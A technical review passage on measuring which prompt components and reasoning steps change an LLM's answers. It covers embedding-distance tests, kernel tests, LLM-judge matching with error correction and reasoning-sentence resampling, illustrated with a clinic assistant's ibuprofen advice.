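| GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.32††† | 0.15 | 0.28†† | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.26† | 0.28† | 0.33†† |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36††† | 0.31†† | 0.30†† | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 0.20 | 0.30† | 0.33†† | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.27† |
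| Gemma-2-9B | 0.41†† | 0.24† | 0.30† | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SmolLM-135M | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.29†† | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.28†† |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| MagicPrompt | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31† | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37†† |

For GPT-4, "Doctor" has a non-significant score of 0.22 and "Comedian" a significant 0.32. Gemma-2-9B has the reverse pattern, with a significant 0.41 for "Doctor" and a non-significant 0.23 for "Comedian". The non-significant scores range from 0.12 to 0.28, so a score of 0.2 isn't unusual. The size of the score alone doesn't determine significance, since 0.24 is significant for Gemma-2-9B and 0.28 isn't for Mistral-7B.

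The two large models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fit the prediction fairly well. None of their eight medical results is significant, while five of the eight others are. In the seven smaller models, 7 of the 28 medical results and 6 of the 28 others are significant. Rauba and colleagues conclude that small models are less robust. That may be true, but a small model that doesn't react to "Act as a comedian" may also be bad at following instructions. MagicPrompt was built to write prompts for an image generator, not to answer questions.

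The table contains 72 tests, and Rauba and colleagues report no correction for multiple testing. If no role had any effect, one would still expect three or four significant results. There are 18, so some of the effects are very likely real. But at most two results can meet the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0007, those for "Comedian" on GPT-4 and on Llama-3.1-8B. The result for "Doctor" on Gemma-2-9B doesn't meet it, so the reversed pattern is weak evidence about that model.

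The results also depend on the measure of difference. Rauba and colleagues repeated the persona test with six measures and, separately, with other embedding models and word-overlap scores. With the JSD, only "Reviewer" and "Child" were significant. With energy distance based on cosine distance, all eight roles were significant, but the four medical roles and the robot scored only about 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the reviewer, 0.11 for the comedian and 0.14 for the child. This suggests that "Act as a doctor" does change the answers, but about a tenth as much as "Act as a comedian". The JSD missed the smaller effects, so its non-significant results did not show that the answers had stayed the same.

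In another run, the researchers varied the length of the prompt from 100 to 900 tokens. At 800 and 900 tokens, no role had a significant effect. At 600 tokens, three of the four medical roles had a significant effect but the comedian role didn't, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that longer contexts make answers more consistent and less distinctive. If so, a component's importance score depends partly on how much other text surrounds it.

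### The cardiovascular study

The second main study tests whether a model responds to relevant changes in its prompt and ignores irrelevant ones. Each prompt gives details such as a patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, and asks for recommendations on cardiovascular disease under the guidelines of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. Rauba and colleagues made control edits, such as a new name for the patient, that shouldn't affect the recommendations. They also made target edits that should, such as a change in cholesterol or diabetes status that moves the patient to a different risk level.

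DBPA gives each edit a p-value. At any threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of target edits with a p-value below it, and the false-positive rate is the same share for control edits. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1 traces a curve of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The area under this curve, the AUC, is again 0.5 for guessing. Rauba and colleagues report an AUC of 0.65 for Mistral-7B, 0.56 for Phi-3-mini and 0.43 for MagicPrompt, which they present as the best, middle and worst cases.

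With a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected only 23% of the target edits for Mistral-7B, 15% for SmolLM-135M and 4% for GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 result is no better than guessing. If these rates measured how well the models adapt their medical advice, GPT-3.5 would be worse at it than SmolLM-135M, which is hard to believe because SmolLM-135M has only 135 million parameters.

The test's low power is a better explanation. The sample answers in Rauba and colleagues' paper are long lists of advice, such as to stop smoking, eat better, exercise and check blood pressure, that would suit almost any patient. A diagnosis of diabetes might add or change one line, which barely moves the embedding of the whole list. If a model also varies its wording a lot, the change is even harder to detect. The same weakness shows up when they keep the prompt fixed and compare other models' answers with GPT-4's.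 MagicPrompt writes image prompts, so one would expect its answers to be very different from GPT-4's, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.37).

The AUC also depends on how many answers the investigator samples, which is not a property of the model. Sampling more answers would at first make target edits easier to detect. But with enough answers, even a new name would probably cause a detectable difference. Nearly all the p-values would then reach the minimum, and the AUC would fall back towards 0.5. Ranking edits by effect size would avoid this problem.

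So the AUC depends on both the model and the test. Rauba and colleagues recommend the AUC only for comparing systems. Even then, the comparison is fair only if the test has about equal power for each system, which is unlikely when some models' answers vary much more than others'.

### What P0 and P1 leave out

DBPA can also miss an effect no matter how many answers are sampled. Suppose the kidney reading is borderline, and the assistant allows ibuprofen in half of its answers and advises against it in the rest. Without the reading, it always allows ibuprofen. Then half of the pairs in P0 agree on the advice, as do half of the pairs in P1. If only the advice varies, the two distributions are identical and the test has no difference to detect, even though the reading changes the advice half of the time.

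The test works in the opposite direction. If the original answers always allow ibuprofen and the altered ones allow it half the time, every pair in P0 agrees but only half the pairs in P1 do. The result can therefore depend on which prompt the investigator treats as the original.

DBPA leaves out the similarities among the answers to the altered prompt. In *Extending Characterizations of Multivariate Laws via Distance Distributions*, Betken, Marjanovic and Proksch (2025) extend an older theorem that, under some technical conditions, two distributions are the same if and only if the distances within the first sample, within the second sample and between the samples all have the same distribution. The extension covers angles between points on a sphere, which is where embeddings scaled to length 1 lie. Adding the missing similarities to DBPA can therefore close this gap.

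### Scoring single words

The same researchers also have a version for single words, distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA), which they describe in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*. Instead of deleting a word, DBSA replaces it with near neighbours. GPT-4 suggests synonyms, so "defendant" becomes "accused", "respondent" or "litigant". The researchers sample 40 answers to each version of the prompt and compare them with the answers to the original by energy distance:

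E = 2 · D(X, Y) − D(X, X) − D(Y, Y)

X is the set of original answers, Y is the set of answers to the altered prompt, and D is the average cosine distance over all pairs. Because the formula includes the distances within Y, it can detect the change in the borderline case. If answers that allow ibuprofen and answers that advise against it are 0.2 apart, and nothing else varies, E is 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

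A permutation test with 500 shuffles gives a p-value for each synonym. DBSA then averages the energy distances and the p-values over all synonyms and all occurrences of the word. Averaging the distances is reasonable, but an average of p-values isn't a p-value. If a word has no effect and the tests of its three synonyms are independent, the average falls below 0.05 only about 0.06% of the time, instead of the 5% expected of a p-value. The average can also hide a real effect, because p-values of 0.002, 0.5 and 0.6 average 0.37.

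Replacing a word with a synonym also tests something different from removing it. If the clinic's prompt calls the kidney function "poor" and the investigator changes this to "weak", the prompt still describes the kidney problem and the assistant gives the same advice. "Poor" then gets a score near zero, although deleting the sentence would reverse the advice. DBSA can find words whose exact choice affects the answer, but a low score doesn't mean that the information had no effect.

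The scores also depend on how close the synonyms are. DBSA's formal definition of sensitivity divides the change in the answers by the size of the change in the word, but the algorithm leaves out this division. A word without a close synonym may therefore get a higher score than one with many. The method also takes a lot of computation. With three synonyms per word, a prompt of a hundred different words requires 12,000 answers to altered prompts.

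The published examples mostly illustrate the method. In a legal contract, DBSA gave high scores to "agreement", "California" and "AI software" and low ones to "product" and "governed". In a clinical prompt, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, which the researchers take as a sign that the model is stable. That may be so, but few significant results are likely anyway, because synonyms preserve most of the information and averaged p-values are rarely low.

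The researchers also compared word rankings between models. The rank correlation was only 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. The models may depend on different words, or the rankings may be mostly noise. Ranking the words twice with fresh answers from the same model would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why this energy distance only compares averages

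*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* recommends energy distance partly because it can capture several features of a distribution. With cosine distance, however, it captures only the mean. To see this, scale every embedding to length 1, so that the cosine distance between u and v is 1 − u · v. Let x̄ be the mean of the scaled embeddings in X, and ȳ the mean of those in Y. The average of u · v over all pairs is the product of the two means, so

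D(X, Y) = 1 − x̄ · ȳ

D(X, X) = 1 − x̄ · x̄

D(Y, Y) = 1 − ȳ · ȳ

Putting these into the formula for E gives

E = 2(1 − x̄ · ȳ) − (1 − x̄ · x̄) − (1 − ȳ · ȳ) = x̄ · x̄ + ȳ · ȳ − 2 x̄ · ȳ = ‖x̄ − ȳ‖²

The energy distance is therefore the squared distance between the two mean embeddings. *From Kinetic Theory to AI* (2025) notes more generally that energy distance reduces to a distance between means when it uses squared distances. This applies here because the cosine distance between two vectors of length 1 is half their squared distance.

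This measure cannot detect a change that leaves the mean embedding the same. Suppose half of the assistant's answers advise against ibuprofen with a long explanation, and the other half allow it in one line. After an edit, half advise against it in one line, and the other half allow it with a long explanation. If advice and length affect the embedding separately, the mean stays the same and E is zero, although the answers are clearly different.

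A change in total spread also affects E, but only slightly. More varied embeddings of length 1 have a shorter mean. If an edit lowers the average similarity among the answers from 0.80 to 0.70 without changing the direction of the mean, the length of the mean falls from about 0.894 to 0.837, and E is only 0.003.

A related method, Prompt Detective, ignores even the length of the mean embeddings, because it compares them by cosine similarity. As *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes it, the method uses this comparison to test whether a service uses a known system prompt. It asks many questions under both system prompts and shuffles the answers to each question separately. This is useful for importance scores because a clinic could test a component on many patients' questions at once without counting the differences between questions as an effect.

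### The value that chance alone produces

Even when a component has no effect, the two sample means differ a little, so E is above zero on average. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDNA*, a method for identifying which model wrote a set of answers, prove how large this chance value is. For n answers to one prompt and m to the other, with the same response distribution, it is

V/n + V/m

where V is the spread of the embeddings, equal to 1 minus the average similarity between two separate answers to the same prompt. In the clinic example V is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. With 10 answers to each prompt, the chance value is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. With 40, it is 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01.

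The table gives the expected energy distance for each component, assuming the answers to each altered prompt also have an average similarity of 0.80 to one another.

| Component removed | Average similarity between original and new answers | E with 10 answers each | E with 40 answers each | E without the chance value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Role line | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
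| Kidney reading | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Formatting instruction | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The chance value arises because D(X, X) and D(Y, Y) include each answer's distance to itself, which is always zero. Leaving these self-distances out of the averages removes it. The estimate for a component with no effect is then zero on average, though it will sometimes be slightly negative. The permutation test doesn't need this correction because the shuffled groups contain the same chance value.

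The formatting instruction still scores higher than the kidney reading, with or without this correction and however many answers the investigator samples. A permutation test would correctly find both effects significant. (It would also count a harmless rewording as a difference, although *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) proposes a test that allows for this.)

### Kernel tests

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a family of measures that can detect more than a shift in the mean. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how alike two answers are, and compares the average likeness within the two sets with the average likeness between them:

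MMD² = K(X, X) + K(Y, Y) − 2 · K(X, Y)

K is the average of the kernel over all pairs. If the kernel is the ordinary product u · v, MMD² is again ‖x̄ − ȳ‖², so DBSA's energy distance is the simplest member of this family. The usual alternative is the Gaussian kernel:

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are the same. *AgentProv* (2026), which uses MMD to audit companies that provide access to models, explains that any "characteristic" kernel has this property. Hu and colleagues show why the Gaussian kernel has it for embeddings of length 1 by expanding MMD² into a weighted sum. The first term is the squared difference between the means, the next compares how the embeddings spread in each direction,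 and later terms compare finer details.

Hu and colleagues compared two distributions in a small constructed example. One always falls on (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the other on (0, 1) or (0, −1). Both have their mean at the origin, so the product kernel gives zero, while the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives 0.40. With four draws per sample, the Gaussian kernel identified the right distribution 92% of the time and the product kernel 58% of the time.

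On real answers, the Gaussian kernel had a much smaller advantage over comparing means alone. Hu and colleagues tried to identify which of 115 models had produced a set of answers, using four answers to each of 20 prompts. When they matched each set to its nearest reference, they were right 81.3% of the time with the Gaussian kernel and 80.4% with the means alone. After they removed the differences between the means, the Gaussian kernel with a trained classifier still identified 27.3% of the sets, while the means alone did no better than chance (0.9%). The shape of the distribution therefore helps identify the model, but most of the information is in the means.

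The Gaussian kernel's sensitivity can also be a drawback. When Hu and colleagues compared freshly sampled answers with the old references, comparing the means alone gave the right result 76.7% of the time, and the Gaussian kernel did so 72.1% of the time. They attribute this to differences between runs, which the Gaussian kernel picks up more easily. For importance scores, it seems best to start with the means and add a Gaussian kernel when the variety of the answers also matters. Both tests can use the same answers, so the second requires no further calls to the model, but it increases the number of tests to correct for.

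Switching from cosine to ordinary Euclidean distance is a less reliable fix. In theory, Euclidean energy distance can detect any difference between two distributions. But embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) reports that in high dimensions Euclidean energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance.

A kernel can compare categories instead of embeddings. *AgentProv* sorts a model's choices into categories. For two choices made in response to the same template, its kernel is 1 if they fall in the same category and 0 otherwise. MMD² then equals the sum of the squared differences between the categories' frequencies. An investigator could sort the clinic assistant's answers into those that allow ibuprofen and those that advise against it. If 5% of the answers allow ibuprofen when the prompt includes the kidney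 reading and all of them do when the reading is removed, the reading scores 0.95² + 0.95², or about 1.8. The formatting instruction scores 0, because removing it doesn't change the advice. The kidney reading finally ranks first, provided that the investigator can sort the answers reliably.

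## Judging whether the answer changed

A person can sort a few dozen answers into those that allow ibuprofen and those that advise against it. An importance analysis may require sorting thousands, so researchers usually use an automated judge.

An investigator can also ask a judge about the specific difference that matters. The patient wants to know whether the advice would have been different without the kidney reading, and a cosine distance of 0.35 can't establish that. The investigator can give a judge instructions such as "Do these answers give the same advice about ibuprofen? Ignore length, layout and other medicines."

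The drawback is that the investigator has to decide beforehand which differences count. If the assistant stops telling patients to call the doctor when their names are missing, a judge with these instructions will ignore the change, but an embedding might detect it. Judges are therefore better for testing a known outcome than for finding unexpected effects.

### Matching, sorting and grading

In the simplest design, the judge compares an answer to the original prompt with an answer to the altered prompt and decides, yes or no, whether they match in the respect that matters. The component's score is the share of pairs that don't match. *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about large collections of documents, asks the judge for an explanation and then a verdict, and tells it not to solve the original problem. The second instruction is sensible because a judge that works out its own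 answer may start grading the answers instead of comparing them.

Matching pairs can miss the same kind of change as DBPA, however. In the example of the borderline kidney reading, the assistant allows ibuprofen in half of its answers with the reading and in all of its answers without it. Half of the pairs across the two prompts don't match, but half of the pairs of answers to the original prompt don't match either, so the reading appears to have no effect.

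Sorting answers into outcome classes avoids this. The judge reads one answer at a time and labels it, for instance as "allows ibuprofen", "advises against it" or "tells the patient to ask a doctor". The investigator then compares how often each label occurs under the two prompts. In the borderline case, "allows ibuprofen" rises from 50% to 100%. With ten answers to each prompt, sorting also takes only 20 calls to the judge, while comparing every original answer with every new one takes 100.

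A judge can also grade how different two answers are, which helps to separate reversed advice from a changed dose. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a scale of 0 for no agreement, 2 for partial agreement and 4 for exact agreement. But judges agree less well with people on finer grades. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), people and judges labelled 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the people on 82.4% of answers when "correct" and "incomplete" counted as the same label, and on 50.0% when they counted separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 68.7% when they counted separately. Both models are old, but *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a related weakness. Judges' scores differed most from human scores when the score depended on a single fact or a niche detail. The clinic's question is similar, because whether the patient may take ibuprofen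 depends on one sentence in a long answer. A yes/no question about that sentence seems safer than a grade for the whole answer.

### Grouping answers by meaning

An investigator who doesn't know the possible outcomes in advance can have a model group the answers by meaning. In an example from *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025), "The capital of France is Paris" and a chattier sentence that also names Paris would go into the same group.

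The best-known way to do this comes from semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty that Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed. As *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, the method uses DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise entailment, and puts two answers in the same group if each one entails the other. One direction isn't enough. "Avoid ibuprofen and take paracetamol" entails "avoid ibuprofen", but the shorter answer doesn't entail the longer one. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy in its simplest form is

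H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

It is zero when all the answers mean the same, and it grows as they spread over more groups.

Semantic entropy is a poor importance score. If the assistant always advises against ibuprofen when the prompt includes the kidney reading and always allows it when the prompt doesn't, the entropy is zero for both prompts even though the advice changed. It is more useful to pool the answers to both prompts, group them by meaning as semantic entropy does, and compare how often each prompt's answers fall into each group.

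Two-way entailment is too strict for clinical use because it separates answers that give the same advice but mention different alternatives. A prompted judge can ignore the alternatives. *Credal Large Language Models* also tries this approach, with a prompt that asks whether two answers to a question are the same. To save calls, the method compares each new answer with only one representative of each existing group. This assumes that matching is transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), but real advice can break this assumption. "Avoid ibuprofen" might match "avoid ibuprofen unless your doctor agrees", which might match "ask your doctor before taking ibuprofen", but the first and last give different advice. The groups then depend on which answer came first, so shuffling the answers to both prompts together would be wise.

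A judge can also split answers that mean the same or merge answers that differ. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits of short factual answers in which judges grouped about 94% correctly. Most of the mistakes were wordy refusals that the judge had split off. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), people and judges each grouped lists of five answers and gave every list a confidence score based on the groups. Their scores were identical for 66% of lists and within one point for 91%. The 66% figure may be lower partly because five answers form ten pairs, and a mistake about any pair can change the score.

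### An influence rule based on matches

Zhou and colleagues needed thousands of judged matches for CREDIT, their method of training models to report what had influenced them. Every piece of information in their study points to a known answer, as the user's suggestion pointed to Lisbon in the trivia example. The model answers once with the information and four times without it. The judge then decides which answers match the suggested one:

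- The information is influential if the answer given with it matches and at most one of the four answers without it does.
- It is non-influential if three or four of the answers without it match.
- If exactly two match, the case stays unscored.
- If the answer given with the information doesn't match, the information is non-influential, whatever the other four answers are.

The last point makes the rule narrower than a semantic-shift score. If suggesting Lisbon changes the model's answer from Madrid to Porto, the rule still counts the suggestion as non-influential.

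Four answers are a small sample, so chance affects the labels. Suppose the model answers Lisbon when it sees the suggestion, and without it gives that answer with probability q. The probability of exactly k matches among the four answers is

P(k) = 4! / (k! · (4 − k)!) · qᵏ · (1 − q)⁴⁻ᵏ

When q is 0.5, the 16 possible patterns of matches and misses are equally likely. One has no matches, four have one, six have two, four have three and one has four. The suggestion is therefore influential with probability 5/16, non-influential with probability 5/16 and unscored with probability 6/16. The table gives the results for other values of q.

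| Match rate without the information | Influential | Unscored | Non-influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 26% | 65% |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 5% | 95% |

The rule works well near the ends of the table. In the middle, a label is weak evidence about the suggestion, because a second run could easily give the opposite label.

Few cases in the study seem to fall between "influential" and "non-influential". Only 1–6% of user suggestions were unscored, although this understates the problem because a suggestion that the model rejected always gets a label. When Zhou and colleagues simulated fresh sets of four answers, 97–98% of the labels stayed the same, as did about 95% among answers that agreed with the suggestion. Their conclusions also held under a stricter rule that requires zero matches for "influential" and four for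 "non-influential" when the model has adopted the suggestion. But most of their questions have one short answer, which a model usually either can or can't produce. Medical advice may well vary more from one answer to the next, and then more cases would fall between the two labels.

The rule also relies on a single answer with the information. As a check, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers with the suggestion and eight without it for a smaller set of questions. Where the rule had detected influence in an untrained model, the suggestion raised the share of matching answers by 82 percentage points on average. Where it had detected none, the rise was only 7–9 points. An investigator who wants a graded importance score can use this rise directly, but this requires more model calls.

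The researchers used these labels to score the models' own reports of what had influenced them. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model named and the share of non-influential ones that it left out. Guessing gives 0.50. The eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, and GPT-5.5 scored highest.

### How well the judge matched answers

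The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, decided whether each answer committed to the suggestion, as opposed to only mentioning it, hedging or declining to answer. Searching for the suggested words would not have been enough, because "Vivaldi wrote it, not Bach" contains the word Bach but rejects it as the answer.

Two people checked 100 of these decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 89 answers and the other on 99. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78 for the first person and 0.98 for the second. The two people agreed with each other on 88 answers, and the judge agreed with them on all 88. That is a good result, but those 88 were probably the easier answers, and a judge with a true error rate of about 3% could still make no mistakes on 88 answers. Most disagreements were about long answers that hedged or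 listed several options.

The judge's mistakes show up more clearly in a separate review of 100 cases in which a trained model had apparently misreported an influence. The reviewers questioned eight of the influence labels. In five of them, the judge had missed a match because the model used different words without the suggestion, such as "rain" for the suggested "raindrops". The suggestion therefore counted as influential although the model hadn't needed it. (These cases came from apparent errors, so 8% is probably higher than the share of bad labels overall.)

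### Correcting a change rate for the judge's errors

If an investigator knows how often a judge makes mistakes, they can correct the measured change rate. This takes two figures. Sensitivity is the share of truly changed pairs that the judge calls changed, and specificity is the share of truly unchanged pairs that it calls unchanged. The observed rate is then

observed rate = sensitivity · true rate + (1 − specificity) · (1 − true rate)

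The first term counts the real changes that the judge notices, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from human-labelled examples.

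*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic figures for a judge's sensitivity and specificity. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments from different reviewers of the same scientific paper as similar or dissimilar, and the researchers checked it on 164 labelled pairs. It correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. For a change rate, "dissimilar" is the positive result, so the sensitivity is 91/94, or 0.968, and the specificity is 61/70, or 0.871.

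Suppose a judge with these error rates compares 200 independent pairs of answers with and without a borderline kidney reading, and reports that the advice changed in 80 of them. The observed rate is 0.40, and the corrected rate is

(0.40 + 0.871 − 1) / (0.968 + 0.871 − 1) = 0.271 / 0.839 ≈ 0.32

The advice changed in about 32% of pairs. Some of these changes would also occur between two answers to the same prompt, so the investigator should estimate that rate in the same way. Even if deleting the patient's name never changed the advice, the same judge would report a change in about 13% of pairs, because it labels 13% of matching pairs as different.

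The correction adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 43% for this example. Judging more answers would narrow the interval, but never to less than about 6.5 percentage points on either side, because the judge's error rates are estimated from only 164 labelled pairs. With too few labels, the corrected rate can be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity in one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

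### When the errors differ between conditions

The formula assumes that the judge makes each kind of error equally often in the labelled examples and in the answers under test. If the investigator uses one pair of error rates for two prompts, the errors must also be equally common under both. When they are, the false alarms cancel, and the true difference between two outcome rates is

observed difference / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

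An ablation can easily break the assumption that the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions. Suppose the assistant advises against ibuprofen in every answer, with or without the formatting instruction. The judge misreads 2% of the short bulleted answers as allowing it. Without the instruction, the advice is buried in several paragraphs, and the judge misreads 12%. The formatting instruction then appears to shift the advice by 10 percentage points. Correcting both figures with the error rates for short answers enlarges this false difference, because the correction divides it by a number below 1.

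The missed match between "rain" and "raindrops" is another example. A model given a suggestion tends to repeat its wording, which is easy to match, while a model without the suggestion uses its own wording. Missed matches are therefore likely to be more common without the suggestion, which makes suggestions look more influential than they are.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such a correction can make the estimate worse. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions, and Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 3 12.7 points below Qwen 2.5. Correcting the scores with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma 3. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge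 and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5.

That judge was grading difficult answers as right or wrong. For GPT-5.4's similarity judgements the same figure is 0.84, so an error this large is unlikely. In either case, the investigator should have people label some answers from each condition and check whether the judge does equally well on both. Separate error rates for each condition remove the bias but need many labels. In Fiedler's biology example, using them moved the estimate to nearly zero, with an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

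### Evidence on the reliability of judges

Most tests of judges concern the quality or correctness of answers, so they are only indirect evidence about matching. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most worrying results. The researchers took 500 medical conversations, each with one criterion for a good reply, and had a model write one reply that met the criterion and one that violated it. A judge should reach opposite verdicts on the two, but Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, did so in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. The researchers acknowledge that some replies may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The result is a good reason to check a small judge before using it, but it is weak evidence about current large models.

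*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested newer judges on a task closer to matching. The judges saw a difficult question, a model's answer and the verified answer, and decided whether the model was right. The study combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 designs, and tested each on 600 answers. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the worst design reached 92.7%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the study took the judges' majority verdict as the correct label whenever at least 90% of the designs agreed, and people decided only the other 47 cases.

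Judge designs with similar accuracy made very different mistakes. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of errors were lenient, meaning the judge accepted a wrong answer, compared with 52.4% with the longest prompt. On the 124 items where nearly all the designs agreed, all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were lenient and none of GPT-5.5's were. This matters for importance scores because a lenient match judge misses real changes, while a strict one reports changes that did not happen. Two investigators with equally accurate judges could therefore report different change rates for the same component. Reasoning effort made no significant difference, so investigators can probably save money by lowering it.

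Fewer studies test matching directly, but they also find high overall agreement. In *SciEGQA* (2025), several judges voted on whether an answer agreed with a reference, and the majority matched human judgement in 184 of 200 cases. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers and agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, often because an answer was consistent with the official one but less specific. GPT-5.4's similarity judgements also contained more missed matches (nine) than false ones (three). *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found 5 wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections in 624 answers, though many of the rejections arose because the reference answers were incomplete. In these studies, a verdict of "same" was more trustworthy than a verdict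 of "different", so an uncorrected change rate would usually be too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested judges that were lenient, however, so this can't be assumed for every judge.

When a judge chooses the better of two answers, their order can affect its choice. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping two summaries reversed the preference in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. Published measurements of this effect are hard to find for judges that decide whether two answers match. The effect may be smaller there, since the judge doesn't have to prefer one answer, and it is easy to check by swapping the answers. Whether two answers match doesn't depend on their order, so if the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts is wrong. A judge that changes its verdict on 6% of pairs must therefore be wrong in at least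 3% of its verdicts across both orders. *Judge's Verdict* averages the judge's scores from both orders, which reduces the effect of order but can't correct mistakes that the judge makes in both.

Length is the more serious concern here, because removing a component often changes how long the answer is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges gave longer medical answers better scores, but they were scoring quality rather than whether two answers matched. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were not consistently less accurate on longer texts, and some did better on them in one dataset. The evidence that length affects matching is mostly that judges have trouble with wordy refusals and long, hedged answers. An investigator can reduce the problem by having the judge first extract the sentence containing the advice from each answer, then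 compare only those sentences.

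## Resampling reasoning steps and counting final answers

Many questions have a short final answer, such as a number or "yes", and a program can compare these answers without an embedding or a judge. Researchers who study reasoning models therefore measure a component's importance by the change in the final answers, and use similarity only to check that the ablation worked.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and in these studies each sentence of that working is a component. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ablate a sentence by cutting the reasoning off just before it and letting the model continue from there. They don't simply delete the sentence, because a gap in the text can have side effects of its own. The model may still write the same thing in other words, in which case the ablation has failed.

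### How the score works

Bogdan and colleagues score a sentence in four steps:

1. Keep the sentence and generate 100 rollouts from the point just after it. A rollout is one complete continuation, up to and including the final answer.
2. Cut the sentence and generate 100 rollouts from the point just before it. Each one starts with a replacement sentence.
3. Embed the original sentence and each replacement, and keep only the rollouts whose replacement has a below-median cosine similarity to the original. The median in their data was 0.8.
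4. Calculate the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers.

If p(a) is the share of final answer a when the sentence stays, and p′(a) is its share among the remaining replacements, the score is

importance = Σ p′(a) · log( p′(a) / p(a) )

Suppose the clinic assistant is a reasoning model, and one sentence of its reasoning is "The kidney reading is poor, so I should check which painkillers are safe." The investigator sorts the final answers by their advice:

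| Rollouts | Advise against ibuprofen | Allow ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Replacement says much the same (50) | 45 | 5 |
| Replacement says something different (50) | 20 | 30 |

The filter removes the middle row. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.4 · log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. Without the filter, 65 of the 100 resampled rollouts advise against ibuprofen, and the score falls to 0.23 because half of the rollouts still contain the idea that resampling was meant to remove.

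The length and layout of the answers don't affect this score, and neither do changes of wording in the reasoning. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead delete single words and look at the next-word probabilities. In one example, deleting "and" changed the most likely next word from "complete" to "significant", a change that may not affect the final answer.

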